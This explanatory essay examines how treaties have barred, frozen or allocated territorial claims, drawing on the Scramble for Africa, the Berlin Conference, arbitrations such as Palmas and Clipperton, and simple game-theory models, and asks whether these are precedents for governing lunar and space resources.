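# Treaties that forestalled territorial races, and whether they are precedents for space

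## What a race for unclaimed territory is, and why space raises the question

A territorial race is a competition in which each state claims unowned territory early because it expects others to claim it if it waits. A government with no present use for a desert, an ice sheet or a stretch of seabed may still send an expedition there, because waiting could mean permanent exclusion. Some of these races have continued until the territory was taken. In other cases, states have made a forestalling agreement, which bars, freezes or allocates claims to a frontier before claimants have taken most of it. If claims are barred, nobody may make one. If they are frozen, existing claims stand, neither accepted nor withdrawn, and no new ones are allowed. If they are allocated, the agreement divides the frontier or sets a procedure for dividing it.

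Most of the evidence comes from five frontiers. European powers divided nearly all of Africa between about 1880 and 1914, and at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they wrote rules for claims while the division was under way. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when seven of them already claimed parts of the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred national claims to the Moon two years before anyone landed there. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) barred national claims to the deep seabed, and a 1994 agreement softened its mining rules to gain the support of industrial states. In the Arctic, coastal states have submitted claims to the continental shelf since 2001 under a procedure in the same convention.

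More remains undecided about the Moon than about any other frontier on that list, and the Moon is getting easier to reach. Launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Belfer Center at Harvard says the lunar south pole, which researchers believe holds water ice, has become a focus of rivalry between the United States and China. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) warned that the first trusted discovery of a scarce lunar resource might set off a "scramble for the Moon". They thought Africa was a better comparison than the American West, where small groups of settlers could take land on their own. Lunar ventures need large resources and state backing.

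Some researchers think fast progress in artificial intelligence could make the question urgent within years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, and that industry beyond Earth could follow. It gives Russia as a historical warning. Russia grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws much of its power from the land it took. A country that seized the solar system's energy and minerals during a short technical lead might likewise keep that lead permanently. Almost all of the Sun's energy is available only in space, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest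 of the world?* (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources there. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* adds that rules for space matter most if nobody has already won the contest on Earth, and 80,000 Hours calls its own long-run case very speculative. If the case is right, though, waiting is risky, because rivals may be able to strike a deal only while neither knows who will lead, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues.

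### Territory, resources and use

A state that owns territory can make law there, keep others out and grant land to whomever it likes. A fishing company on the high seas owns only the fish it catches, not the water they came from. The crew of a research station may have only the freedom to be there and work, without owning the ground or anything in it. Disputes over frontiers are often about which of these rights someone is asserting. Appropriation means taking territory or resources as one's own so as to exclude others, whether by claim, use or occupation.

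The Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use the Moon but forbids national appropriation of it by any means. It does not settle who owns ice once someone has dug it up. No one can own outer space, the space lawyer Tanja Masson-Zwaan told S&P Global, "but that doesn't answer the question of whether you can own the resources". The US Congress answered that question for American citizens in 2015 with a law that promotes their right to recover space resources commercially. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) notes that the same law rules out any American claim to sovereignty over a celestial body. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sees an apparent conflict between such national laws and the treaty's promise that exploration and use will benefit all countries.

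Use alone can also come close to ownership, as Elvis and colleagues illustrate with a thought experiment. A few ridges near the lunar poles, called "peaks of eternal light", are in sunlight almost all the time. They cover about one square kilometre altogether, and some lie close to dark craters that may hold ice, so they are the obvious place for a power supply. Suppose a state lays a bare wire about 100 metres long down one of the ridges, as a radio telescope for watching the Sun without interruption. The treaty obliges the state to open its equipment to visitors from other countries, and obliges the visitors to give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations. But any vehicle that came near the wire would spoil its data or knock over its supports, so no visit could avoid interfering. The state could therefore keep others off the ridge without claiming it, just by asking them to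 respect the experiment.

Other governments would object. They could ask for consultations or dismiss the telescope as a pretext. Elvis and colleagues found no mechanism for resolving such a dispute and no remedy for the state that lost access.

### Why states claim too early

A rush for land wastes money even when nobody fights over it. The economist David Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) shows this with an example about farming. Some farmers in the East have resources that earn 200 a year. On an empty plot in the West, the same resources would earn less at first, but the return there rises by 10 every year. The best time to move is the year when the western return reaches 200. But if the plot goes to whoever arrives first, a farmer who waits that long will lose it. One farmer will accept a loss of 10 to arrive a year early and own all the later gains, another will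 go two years early to beat the first, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, someone occupies the plot ten years too soon, at which point the early losses exactly cancel the later gains and the race has used up the whole benefit of opening up the land.

In 1893, settlers in Oklahoma lined up and raced for plots of land at the sound of a gun. The Foundation for Teaching Economics' *The Oklahoma Land Rush* uses the episode to teach that the resources spent on speed had better uses.

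Haddock names the deep-sea floor and the Moon as assets open to this kind of waste. Within a country, the government can prevent it by taking title to all the empty land and selling it plot by plot, so that buyers have no reason to arrive early. Haddock notes that this remedy ignores the competition between countries to be that government. No authority above states can take title to territory and sell it to them, and the nearest substitute is an agreement among the states themselves.

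### A game with two states

A simple game shows why such an agreement is hard to keep. Suppose two states can each claim a frontier worth 10, and a claim costs 3 for the expedition and outposts. If both hold back, they share the frontier and each gets 5. If one claims alone, it gets 10 minus 3, or 7, and the other gets nothing. If both claim, they split the frontier and each pays 3, leaving each with 2.

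Each state does better by claiming, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, claiming brings 7 and holding back brings 5. If the rival claims, claiming brings 2 and holding back brings 0. Both states therefore claim and end up with 2, although each would have had 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rabitz (2023), in *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation*, describes situations of this type as inherently biased against cooperation, and judges the structure of the space-resources problem to be unfavourable too. More states would increase the waste. A third state would still gain by entering, because a third of 10 is more than the cost of 3, and the three would then spend 9 to divide 10.

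A bare promise to hold back does not help, because a state that breaks it still gets 7 instead of 5. The agreement has to lower the value of a claim, for example by denying it recognition. If other governments treat a claim as void, lenders hesitate, buyers worry about their title to whatever they import, and the claimant has to guard the territory on its own. Suppose an unrecognised claim therefore yields only half its value, and the other half is lost to everyone. A lone claimant now gets 5 minus 3, or 2. Two claimants each get 2.5 minus 3, a loss of 0.5.

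| | Claims at full value | Claims at half value |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each |
| One claims alone | 7 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other |
| Both claim | 2 each | −0.5 each |

Holding back now wins whatever the rival does: 5 beats 2, and 0 beats −0.5. Nobody has to enforce anything on the frontier itself.

With these numbers, a state should hold back whatever its rival does if a claim keeps less than 60 per cent of its value, and should claim whatever its rival does if the claim keeps more than 80 per cent. Between those figures, each state does best by copying the other, so two states will both hold back if they trust each other and both claim if they do not, even when the frontier and the costs are the same. Many real frontiers probably fall in this middle range, where a rumour of an expedition can start a race.

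The outcome then depends on whether other states would refuse recognition. They may be tempted to grant it, for instance in exchange for recognition of their own claims. A clear rule helps. Forethought suggests that other countries are more likely to step in while they still can if a grab plainly violates international law. The telescope on the ridge is a harder case because it does not clearly break any rule.

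### What the game leaves out

The game does not include war. A claim costs 3 whether or not anyone resists, but in a real war both sides can lose more than the frontier is worth, and fear of that can push states towards an agreement. The capacity for violence can also shape the agreement's terms. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Francois and Polanco (2026) ask why governments subsidise research that would help their firms seize resources from others in space, even though international law makes those governments liable for the damage. They argue that a government whose firms are better equipped for conflict can push for more favourable terms in a treaty that outlaws such conflict.

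The example also assumes that the two players are equally strong, which states seldom are. Suppose one could hold eight-tenths of the frontier if both claimed it. The weaker state would gain 2 but spend 3, so it would stay away, and the stronger one would take everything for a net 7. An equal share is worth less, at 5, so the stronger state will sign only if the agreement gives it more than 7 of the 10, or if it would lose something elsewhere by breaking the agreement. This may be why some forestalling agreements look unfair, and stronger states may not sign some of the fair ones.

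The figure of 10 includes only the claimants' gains, and its most serious omission is the effect on people who already live on the frontier. Haddock observes that the interior of the United States was legally unowned only because the law did not recognise American Indians as its owners. European governments treated much of Africa in a similar way. A deal that spares the claimants a costly race can still be a disaster for the inhabitants of such a place. The Moon, the deep seabed and Antarctica have no native population, so they avoid the worst harm of the African case and are easier to compare with one another than with Africa.

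### Three tests of success

The simplest test of a forestalling agreement is whether new claims stopped. The agreement deserves credit only if some state was able and willing to claim territory, because a frontier that nobody can reach will stay unclaimed with or without a treaty. Appropriation in every form should also count, because states that stop proclaiming sovereignty but start fencing off the best sites for their equipment are still racing for territory.

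A harder test is whether the agreement held once the territory gained value. If the frontier in the half-value game is worth 20 instead of 10, two states that hold back get 10 each and a lone claimant gets 7, so neither gains by claiming alone. But if one state claims, the other now gets 2 by claiming too and nothing by holding back. The penalty that once made restraint the best choice whatever the other state did now works only if each state trusts the other to hold back. Rabitz cites an observer of the Antarctic minerals talks who held that governments wanted rules early because a commercial discovery would make agreement "immeasurably more difficult". Decades without a race for worthless territory are therefore weak evidence that a treaty works, and the most informative cases are those in which someone found something valuable.

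It also matters who an agreement leaves out, whether the inhabitants, as in Africa, or states that were too poor, too late or not yet independent when others wrote the rules. An agreement among a few capable powers can stop all new claims and still reserve the frontier for its members. That is unjust even if the outsiders can do nothing about it. It also weakens the agreement once they grow strong enough to stake their own claims, because they never accepted its rules.

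## How states acquire title to land that belongs to no one

The two-state game assumed that both rivals knew what counted as a claim. Real governments have often disagreed about this. Some have relied on a sailor's sighting of an island, others on a proclamation read aboard a ship or a flag that hunters put up. The rule of acquisition shapes much of the race, because what a state must do before others treat land as its own affects how early it has to move and how much it has to spend.

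Lawyers traditionally list five ways for a state to gain territory. In cession, another state hands it over, as Spain handed the Philippines to the United States in 1898. Conquest means taking it in war, which modern law no longer accepts. Accretion occurs when rivers or seas slowly add land to a coast. Prescription gives title to a state that has governed a place openly and without challenge for a long time, even if someone else once had a better right. Occupation is how a state acquires land that has no owner, so it matters most on a frontier. The term here does not refer to an army holding enemy territory.

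Land that belongs to no state is called terra nullius, Latin for "nobody's land", and is open to occupation. The International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara (Advisory Opinion)* (1975) treats this status as a condition of valid occupation.

A state that wants title by occupation needs both an intention to act as sovereign and some actual display of authority. Fishermen who camp on an island every summer give their government no title if it takes no interest in the place. A government that only prints the island on its maps has shown at most an intention. Most disputes are about how much display of authority is enough.

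### Seeing an island and governing it

Palmas, also called Miangas, is about two miles long and lies roughly halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the Nanusa islands, then part of the Dutch East Indies. It had about 750 inhabitants and, according to Gaubatz's *The Island of Palmas*, little strategic or economic value. When the American general Leonard Wood visited in 1906, he discovered that the Dutch regarded it as theirs, although it lay inside the boundaries of the Philippines that Spain had ceded to the United States. The two governments eventually asked a Swiss jurist, Max Huber, to decide who owned it.

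The American case began with a Spanish explorer who saw the island in October 1526. Huber (1928), in *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)*, found no evidence that the Spanish had landed then or governed the island later. He was willing to assume that in 1526 seeing land was enough to own it. But he held that a state must maintain a right it has gained by meeting the law's requirements as they change, and by the nineteenth century the law required effective occupation, meaning an actual, continuing display of state authority. By then, discovery gave at most an "inchoate" title, a provisional claim that the discoverer had to complete by occupying the land within a reasonable time. Spain had not done so in more than 370 years, so it did not own the island and could not cede it to the United States.

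The Dutch had little evidence of governing Palmas. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company had contracts that made the princes of the Sangi islands its vassals, and Palmas belonged to the princes' states. A tax table listed 88 islanders who owed one florin each, and in 1896 a colonial official gave the local headman a Dutch coat of arms. Yet in 1895 the islanders had told a visiting official that no European had ever been there before. Huber thought it unreasonable to expect frequent acts of government on a small, distant island, and he awarded it to the Netherlands. He added that even if the Dutch had only begun to establish their authority, this would outweigh an old sighting. He also rejected the argument that Palmas was American because it belonged geographically to the Philippines.

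Huber insisted on real government because a state that owns territory has to protect the rights and citizens of other states there, in return for the right to keep those states from governing it. A state that has only seen the territory from a ship cannot provide that protection.

### An island where nobody lived

The king of Italy was much less demanding three years later, when arbitrating a dispute over Clipperton, a small island in the Pacific. In November 1858 a French naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, came within about half a mile of the island on a merchant ship and drew up a declaration on board that it was French for ever. A few of the crew got ashore with difficulty. The crew sailed away three days later without leaving any sign of sovereignty on the island. The French consulate in Honolulu published the declaration in a local newspaper, *The Polynesian*. France then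 did nothing on the island for almost forty years.

In November 1897 a French warship found three men on Clipperton collecting guano for a San Francisco company under an American flag. The United States told France that it claimed no rights there. Mexico believed it had inherited the island from Spain and knew nothing of the French proclamation. In December it sent a gunboat because of a false rumour that Britain wanted the island, and the sailors replaced the American flag with a Mexican one. France protested, and in 1909 the two countries agreed to let the king decide.

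In his January 1931 award, *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (printed in 1933), Victor Emmanuel III found no proof that Spain had discovered Clipperton or exercised authority over it, so it was terra nullius when the French arrived. He agreed that taking possession must be real, not fictitious, and that a state normally does this by setting up an organisation on the spot that can enforce its rights. But he reasoned that an uninhabited place is at a state's undisputed disposal from the moment the state appears there, and the occupation is then complete. He also held that France had no duty to notify other governments, because the 1885 agreement that imposed that duty concerned African coasts, and that France had not lost the island by neglect, because it had never meant to give it up.

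This is hard to reconcile with Palmas, which required a state to maintain its title by continuing to display authority. The German journal that printed the king's award added a footnote referring readers to Huber's reasoning in Palmas instead of criticizing the award in detail. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that Clipperton was empty and no rival government had acted there before 1897. Huber himself accepted that authority over uninhabited places could be intermittent. Still, the Clipperton award let France keep the island on the basis of one visit and a newspaper notice that never reached the government of Mexico, the rival claimant.

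### When a rival appears

Ice covers five-sixths of Greenland, and for most of the island's modern history Denmark's colonies were on the west coast. Between 1915 and 1921 Denmark asked other governments to recognise its sovereignty over the whole island, so that none of them would take the parts it had not colonised. Norway refused, because the Danish trade monopoly would then extend to the east coast and end Norwegian hunting and fishing there. In June 1931 some Norwegian hunters raised their flag on the east coast. Norway's foreign minister first called this "an entirely private act", but on 10 July the government adopted it and placed the area under Norwegian sovereignty. The two countries were already preparing to take the dispute to court, and Norway said its legal position in the case had obliged it to act. Denmark sued within two days.

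In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Denmark against Norway. The judges observed that earlier tribunals had often accepted very little actual government as evidence of sovereignty if the other side could not show a superior claim, especially in thinly populated countries. Until 1931 no state but Denmark had claimed sovereignty over Greenland. Danish kings had made laws for the whole island, though these mostly dealt with activity in the colonies, and many countries had signed trade treaties that excluded Greenland at Denmark's request. The judges also held that undertakings Norway had given on three occasions prevented it from occupying any part of the island.

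The historian Janice Cavell notes that people often cite the case to show that a state needs to do little to gain title in polar regions. That is true only if its rival has done even less. A claimant with no rival can do little, but once one appears, each has a reason to do more than the other. After 1921, with Norway disputing its position, Denmark regulated hunting in Greenland, divided the island into provinces, encouraged expeditions and sent a state vessel to inspect the east coast. The judges counted all this in its favour. Tribunals limit this incentive by ignoring what the parties do after a "critical date", usually the day the dispute comes to a head. But a state that expects such a cut-off has a reason to act just before it, and Norway's hurry in July 1931 looks like an example.

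### One island under four rules

Suppose two equally rich states know of an island that will be useless for 30 years and then worth 100. A voyage there costs 2, and a staffed station costs 5 a year. Interest can be ignored.

If the first sighting gives title, both states sail at once. They spend 4 between them, or more if they pay for faster ships, and may then dispute for centuries which of them saw the island first. If the first published notice gives title, they also hurry, but a state that reads its rival's notice in time can save 2 by keeping its ship at home. Under either rule, claims are so cheap that a state with 100 to spend could claim fifty such islands without using any of them.

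If the rule requires permanent presence, neither state settles at the start, because 30 years of upkeep would cost 150. Each would like to arrive just before the island becomes useful but, as with Haddock's farmers, competition makes the date earlier until someone settles in year 10. That state spends 100 on twenty years of pointless upkeep and gains nothing overall. However, the same 100 buys only one island instead of fifty, and the two governments have ten years to agree not to race.

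The last possibility is that no act gives title. The law might assign the island to the state with the nearest coast, or to nobody, and in either case a state would gain no title by sending a ship. Coastal states already hold rights to the continental shelf without having to occupy it.

| Rule | First state moves | Spent on the race | Islands a state could claim for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting | At once | 4 or more | 50 |
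| First notice | At once | 2 to 4 | 50 |
| First permanent presence | Year 10 | 100 | 1 |
| No act counts | Never | 0 | None |

Huber's inchoate title combines two of these rules. If a discoverer had to occupy the island within fifteen years, it would sail at once but wait until year 15 to start paying for a station, at a total cost of 77. That wastes less than an open race to settle, because the rival has to stay away in the meantime, but it also brings the first claims forward to the start.

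The last rule, which gives land to the state with the nearest coast, is the least wasteful, but states can still argue over who draws the line. It would have been a poor guide to Palmas, which lies about halfway between the two sides, and it would leave nothing for a state with no coast nearby. The rules that are easy to satisfy are unfair in a different way, because they give the frontier to whichever state already has ships. Requiring permanent presence at least gives a poorer state some time to catch up.

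France and Norway fitted their behaviour to what they thought a tribunal would require, France through Lieutenant de Kerwéguen's carefully drafted act and Norway through its timing in 1931. This suggests that governments do not simply take what they want and leave lawyers to justify it later. But Palmas and Clipperton were worth little, and all the governments involved had agreed to let a third party decide. A state that expected an enormous gain might prefer to keep the territory and refuse to go before a tribunal.

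### Land with people on it

These rules were made for competition between states and took little account of the people who lived on the land. Taxes paid by the Palmas islanders helped prove the Dutch case, but the arbitrator's only task was to choose between the Netherlands and the United States. In the Greenland case, the Permanent Court of International Justice had to consider whether the medieval Norse settlements had fallen to the Inuit, and whether the Norwegian king had lost the country as a result. It answered that conquest could transfer sovereignty only through a war between two states, so a massacre of settlers by the "aboriginal population" would not count. The king's claim therefore survived for centuries while the Inuit were the country's only inhabitants. Ørebech re-examines the case in *Terra nullius, Inuit Habitation and Norse Occupation* and notes that indigenous groups with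 their own social and political organisation may be an obstacle to an occupying power.

Powerful states also kept redefining terra nullius to suit themselves, so those that wanted land decided who counted as its owner. Ammoun (1975), in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Ammoun*, repeats a short history by the Algerian diplomat Mohammed Bedjaoui. In Roman times, any land that was not Roman belonged to nobody. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the term covered land without a Christian ruler, and in the nineteenth it covered land outside the "so-called civilised" states. Ammoun preferred the jurist Vattel's view that only uninhabited land is terra nullius.

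Ammoun was writing as a judge in the Western Sahara case. Spain had colonised the territory from 1884, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had belonged to no one at the time. The judges unanimously answered no. The territory's people were mostly nomads, but they lived in organised tribes under chiefs who could represent them, and had customary rules about pasture and wells. According to the opinion, colonial powers of the period generally acquired such territory through agreements with local rulers, not by occupation. Spain had justified its own protectorate in this way. Title acquired by agreement with people already there is "derivative", which implies that the land had not been ownerless.

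Morocco argued that Western Sahara had been Moroccan, and cited the Greenland judgment to show that a little authority was enough in a desert. The judges disagreed because organised tribes constantly crossed the territory and often fought each other, so a few ambiguous signs of a distant ruler's authority were weaker evidence there than they would have been in a nearly empty place.

Ammoun took a darker view of colonial practice and wrote that the powers at the Berlin Conference had regarded sub-Saharan Africa as one immense terra nullius. This is partly a disagreement about whether to judge colonial practice by its treaties or by its results. A government that asks a chief to sign a treaty has admitted that he has something to give, but it may still take everything. The judges did not decide whether such treaties were valid, but their opinion made it much harder to call inhabited land legally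 empty. *International Court of Justice in its Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara*, from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive, describes the opinion as an authoritative rejection of that idea. Australia's High Court also rejected it in 1992, in the Mabo case on indigenous land rights.

### What carries over to lifeless places

The main objection to terra nullius does not apply to a lifeless moon, which would meet even Vattel's strict definition. The relevant decisions are therefore those about remote and empty land, and Clipperton is the most worrying. If its rule applied in space, a state might acquire a crater by landing a small probe and publicly announcing its claim. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation rules this out for its members.

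Part of the criticism still applies, though. A place can belong to nobody without being available to the first state that gets there. Huber noted that any state may act on both the high seas and unowned land, but only the land can become a state's territory. A moon's being empty doesn't determine which of the two it should be treated like, so states have to choose. The history of terra nullius is a reason to check whether the states choosing are also the ones best placed to take it. If others took the Moon, countries without rockets would lose only future opportunities, which is a smaller wrong than losing a homeland, but with a frontier as large as the solar system, the loss could still be very large.

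## The Scramble for Africa and why the Berlin Conference did not stop it

The governments that wrote rules for claiming land in Africa were also the ones taking it. Africans still ruled most of the continent when these governments met in Berlin in the winter of 1884–85, but within thirty years Europeans held nearly all of it.

The geographer Alexander Supan put the colonial powers' share of Africa at 10.8 per cent in 1876. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914* puts it at barely 20 per cent in 1880, mostly along the coast. Part of the gap may come from different ideas of control, since a trading fort could dominate a district without governing it. The outcome is clearer. By 1914, according to the history *Europe and Africa*, Europeans had occupied or controlled more than 10.9 million of the continent's 11.5 million square miles, about 95 per cent. Only Ethiopia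 and Liberia were still independent.

### From trading posts to colonies

Until about 1880, European governments mostly refused to expand inland. Traders, missionaries and colonial agents often asked them to, but officials at home did not want to pay for larger territories of uncertain value. Then several rivalries grew at once. On the Congo, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley collected treaties from local rulers for King Leopold II of Belgium, while a naval officer, Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, collected them for France. Britain took control of Egypt in 1882 to protect the Suez Canal, its route to India, and to keep France out (Bolt 2016, *The Partitioning of Africa*). In 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, began to fear that Britain and France would claim the whole continent. He doubted that colonies were much use, but he claimed Togo, Cameroon and what is now Namibia, and called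 a conference.

The Berlin Conference opened on 15 November 1884 and ended on 26 February 1885. European powers made most of their claims afterwards. Germany declared a protectorate over Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, in 1885. Between 1889 and 1894 the main powers signed treaties that divided most of the interior outside the Sahara. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, used historical maps to measure the pace of this division. They counted land more than 300 kilometres from the sea as interior, and a border as final if it matched the colonial map of 1960.

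| Year | Share of the interior claimed | Share of border length in final form |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 18% |
| 1895 | 58% | 43% |
| 1902 | 90% | 61% |

Europeans had already claimed 56 per cent of the coastal land by 1887. They also claimed land well before they controlled it. Britain did not defeat the Sokoto Caliphate, in today's northern Nigeria, until 1903, and fought the Igbo in the south until 1910.

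### What the powers agreed in Berlin

Fourteen states attended, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire. Most of the treaty they signed, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, is about trade. Merchants and ships of every nation were to have equal access to the Congo basin and a belt of land reaching to the Indian Ocean. The signatories banned trade monopolies and import duties there, though they could reconsider the ban on duties after twenty years. They promised only to respect the neutrality of a territory in this zone if its ruling power declared it neutral, and to try mediation before going to war over the region. In side agreements, they also recognised the Congo state that Leopold was building behind a supposedly international association.

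Only two articles set rules for new claims. Article 34 required a power that took new land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35 required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

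Articles 34 and 35 of the Berlin Conference's General Act imposed only light duties. They did not apply to the interior or to land a power already held. Article 34 mentions protectorates, but Article 35 mentions only occupied regions. In a protectorate, a European power took over a ruler's foreign relations but was supposed to leave internal affairs alone. The Act set no maximum size for a claim, no deadline for establishing authority and no penalty for failing to do so.

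The vagueness was partly deliberate. Germany was new to Africa and wanted a strict test of control, which would have weakened the older empires' claims. Britain resisted this, and Paine and colleagues say in an appendix to *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that this led to the loose standard. They add that Europeans had already occupied many of the coastal places where the standard applied.

### How the rules helped claimants

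A government that wanted a stretch of African coast could take it and notify the other powers. A rival could object by citing an earlier claim, but without one it had little basis to object, so every power had a reason to collect claims before it needed them. A customs house and a few soldiers might then be enough to satisfy Article 35.

The Berlin Act set no test for claims to inland territory. The powers came to accept treaties with African rulers as proof of a claim, and a treaty with a king covered all the land subject to him, so one treaty could support a claim to a whole state. British agents signed an average of 0.9 such treaties a year between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year from 1884 to 1893.

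Eventually two powers' claims meet and they negotiate a border. Even a claim that neither wants to use is then worth having, because its owner can trade it. In 1890 Germany accepted British control of Uganda and gave up Witu, on the East African coast, in a deal that brought it Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea. Nothing in this sequence forces a government to stop claiming territory.

In the two-state game, both states held back when other states' refusal to recognise their claims halved the value of each claim. The powers in Berlin did the reverse by telling each other how to get claims recognised. Cheap treaties also lowered the cost of claiming. If a claim costs 1 instead of 3, a lone claimant gets 9 and two claimants get 4 each, while a state that holds back alone still gets nothing. Both states still claim, but together they waste 2 instead of 6. The claimants gain from this,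 which may explain why they signed an agreement that did nothing to end the race.

The colonial powers also wanted an orderly division. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* describes the result as a legal framework for dividing Africa with as little violent conflict among them as possible. Britain, France, Germany and Portugal did avoid fighting one another over African frontiers before 1914, although Britain and France came close at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. Later border treaties probably did much to prevent such fighting. The promises about the Congo basin fared badly, as monopolies took over much of its trade and the First World War reached it.

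### Whether Berlin partitioned Africa

The Berlin Conference produced frontiers only for Leopold's Congo, and later agreements changed most of those. Paine and colleagues traced all 107 borders between African colonies and found that the median border first appeared in 1891 and had its last major change in 1908. Their findings contradict the popular story that diplomats in Berlin divided Africa with a ruler. *Colonial Rule and Religious Change* (2026), which uses colonial boundaries to study religion, still treats them as largely the work of the conference.

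It is harder to tell whether the conference mattered in other ways. The German Federal Foreign Office accepts that the conference drew no borders but calls it a catalyst, arguing that once a flag was no longer enough to claim territory, powers had to push their rule inland. The Act's text does not fit this argument well, because both articles apply only to the coast. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that powers often claimed land in the interior without showing that they had effectively occupied it. Paine and colleagues think the rules just acknowledged what Europeans were already doing. The jump in treaties after 1884 does not settle whether the conference mattered, because the same rivalry produced both.

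The evidence that the Berlin Conference influenced the scramble is better for the months before it met. Britain hurried to collect treaties along the Niger, and Germany claimed land in several parts of Africa, to strengthen their positions at the talks. If governments expect a negotiation to confirm existing claims, they will want to make more of them before it starts, so even a proposal for talks about a frontier can set off a rush. The "critical date" in a territorial lawsuit, after which new acts generally can't strengthen a claim, creates the same incentive.

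The Act may also have made it easier to turn protectorates into colonies. Many rulers had signed away only their foreign relations, but Europeans later took over internal government as well. The legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz read the Act as an agreement among the powers to let each other do this. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, observes that international lawyers treat the conference as central while historians have often doubted its importance, and thinks they differ because both neglect how such legal regimes work as systems. The disagreement shrinks if borders are set aside, because although the powers did not divide Africa in Berlin, they confirmed that a claimant needed to satisfy only the other claimants.

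### Why the race began in the 1880s

Europeans had traded on African coasts for four centuries without taking much of the interior, so any explanation of the Scramble has to account for why they suddenly began to take it.

One possible explanation for the scramble is that conquest became easier. In the early nineteenth century, between a quarter and a half of Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died, mostly of malaria. Quinine cut the death rate from the 1840s onwards, steamboats made transport cheaper, and the Maxim machine gun later gave small European forces a large advantage. Many African armies had guns too, but most were old and few were machine guns. But quinine came into use some forty years before the scramble, so it cannot by itself explain the timing.

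Still, a lower cost can start a race even if no one wants the land more. If a claim in the two-state game costs 6, a lone claimant gets 4, which is less than the 5 it gets when both hold back, and two claimants lose 1 each. Neither state claims, even without a treaty. Once the cost falls below 5, both claim. High costs may explain why European states held back in Africa earlier.

Other historians begin their explanation with crises in Africa. The end of the Atlantic slave trade weakened rulers who had grown rich from it, and opponents with imported guns fought elites who worked with Europeans. Disorder hurt trade and gave rival powers a chance to intervene. Bolt finds that this explanation fits Egypt well, and Tunisia and Zanzibar to some extent. It does not fit the Congo, where agents went looking for treaties, or the Muslim states of the western savannah, which usually tried hard to avoid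 war. European officers at remote posts caused some of the crises themselves by seizing land without orders.

The economic explanation for the scramble is stronger for West Africa than for the continent as a whole. It holds that during the long depression in late nineteenth-century Europe, manufacturers wanted new buyers and cheap raw materials. But Africa made up only a small fraction of most European countries' trade, investment outside Egypt and South Africa was marginal, and Portugal took huge territories before it had industrialised. For West Africa, Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?*, found that African export prices rose sharply relative to import prices between 1835 and 1885. The region also mattered far more to French imperial trade than to British, which helps explain why France led the conquest there. France made its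 conquests near the peak of these relative prices, which then fell for decades.

Fear of exclusion best explains why so many governments moved at once. Bismarck claimed colonies he did not much want, and Britain, which in 1880 had little interest in new African territory, ended up with land from Egypt to the Cape. Even a vague hope of gain is enough to make states compete if the loss would be permanent, and explorers' reports kept such hopes alive. This answers the main criticism Bolt reports, that states would not quarrel over land from which they expected nothing. The explanations are therefore more compatible than they first seem, since cheaper conquest made the race possible, rumours of wealth made governments think they had much to lose, and fear drew in those that would otherwise have stayed out.

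### Claims on land nobody had mapped

Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, defended claiming land for later use in a speech at the Colonial Institute in March 1893. The Spectator reported his complaint that he had twenty frontier questions in progress, and that the disputed places were almost never on the charts when proper ones arrived. He favoured expansion anyway, arguing that the world is not elastic and that Britain was "pegging out claims" for the future, as miners do. Press Association's *Imperial Federation*, a cable report of the same speech, also gives as a reason his belief that his "race" should mould the world according to Anglo-Saxon ideas.

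Rosebery was in the same position as Haddock's farmers, who settle too early for fear that someone else will take the land. His speech also shows why rivals who don't know what a frontier holds won't necessarily share it. Each power in Africa could be unsure what the land was worth and still be fairly sure that it would do better by claiming first.

The Spectator saw a problem with the mining comparison, because Australian miners' law required a man who pegged out a claim to work it or let someone else "jump" it. The magazine feared that Britain would annex African kingdoms and then neither govern nor improve them. If the powers had applied the miners' rule to the interior, each claim would have cost more and they might have made fewer. The rule would not necessarily have helped the inhabitants, who might have come under direct foreign rule sooner.

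### What partition cost Africans

No African polity took part in the Berlin Conference, and the powers consulted no African representatives. A week before the powers signed the Act, the *Lagos Observer* wrote that the world had perhaps "never witnessed a robbery on so large a scale" (quoted from the historian Godfrey Uzoigwe in African Arguments' *A robbery on so large a scale*, 2024). The signatories promised in Article 6 to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", but they gave those peoples no way to enforce the promise.

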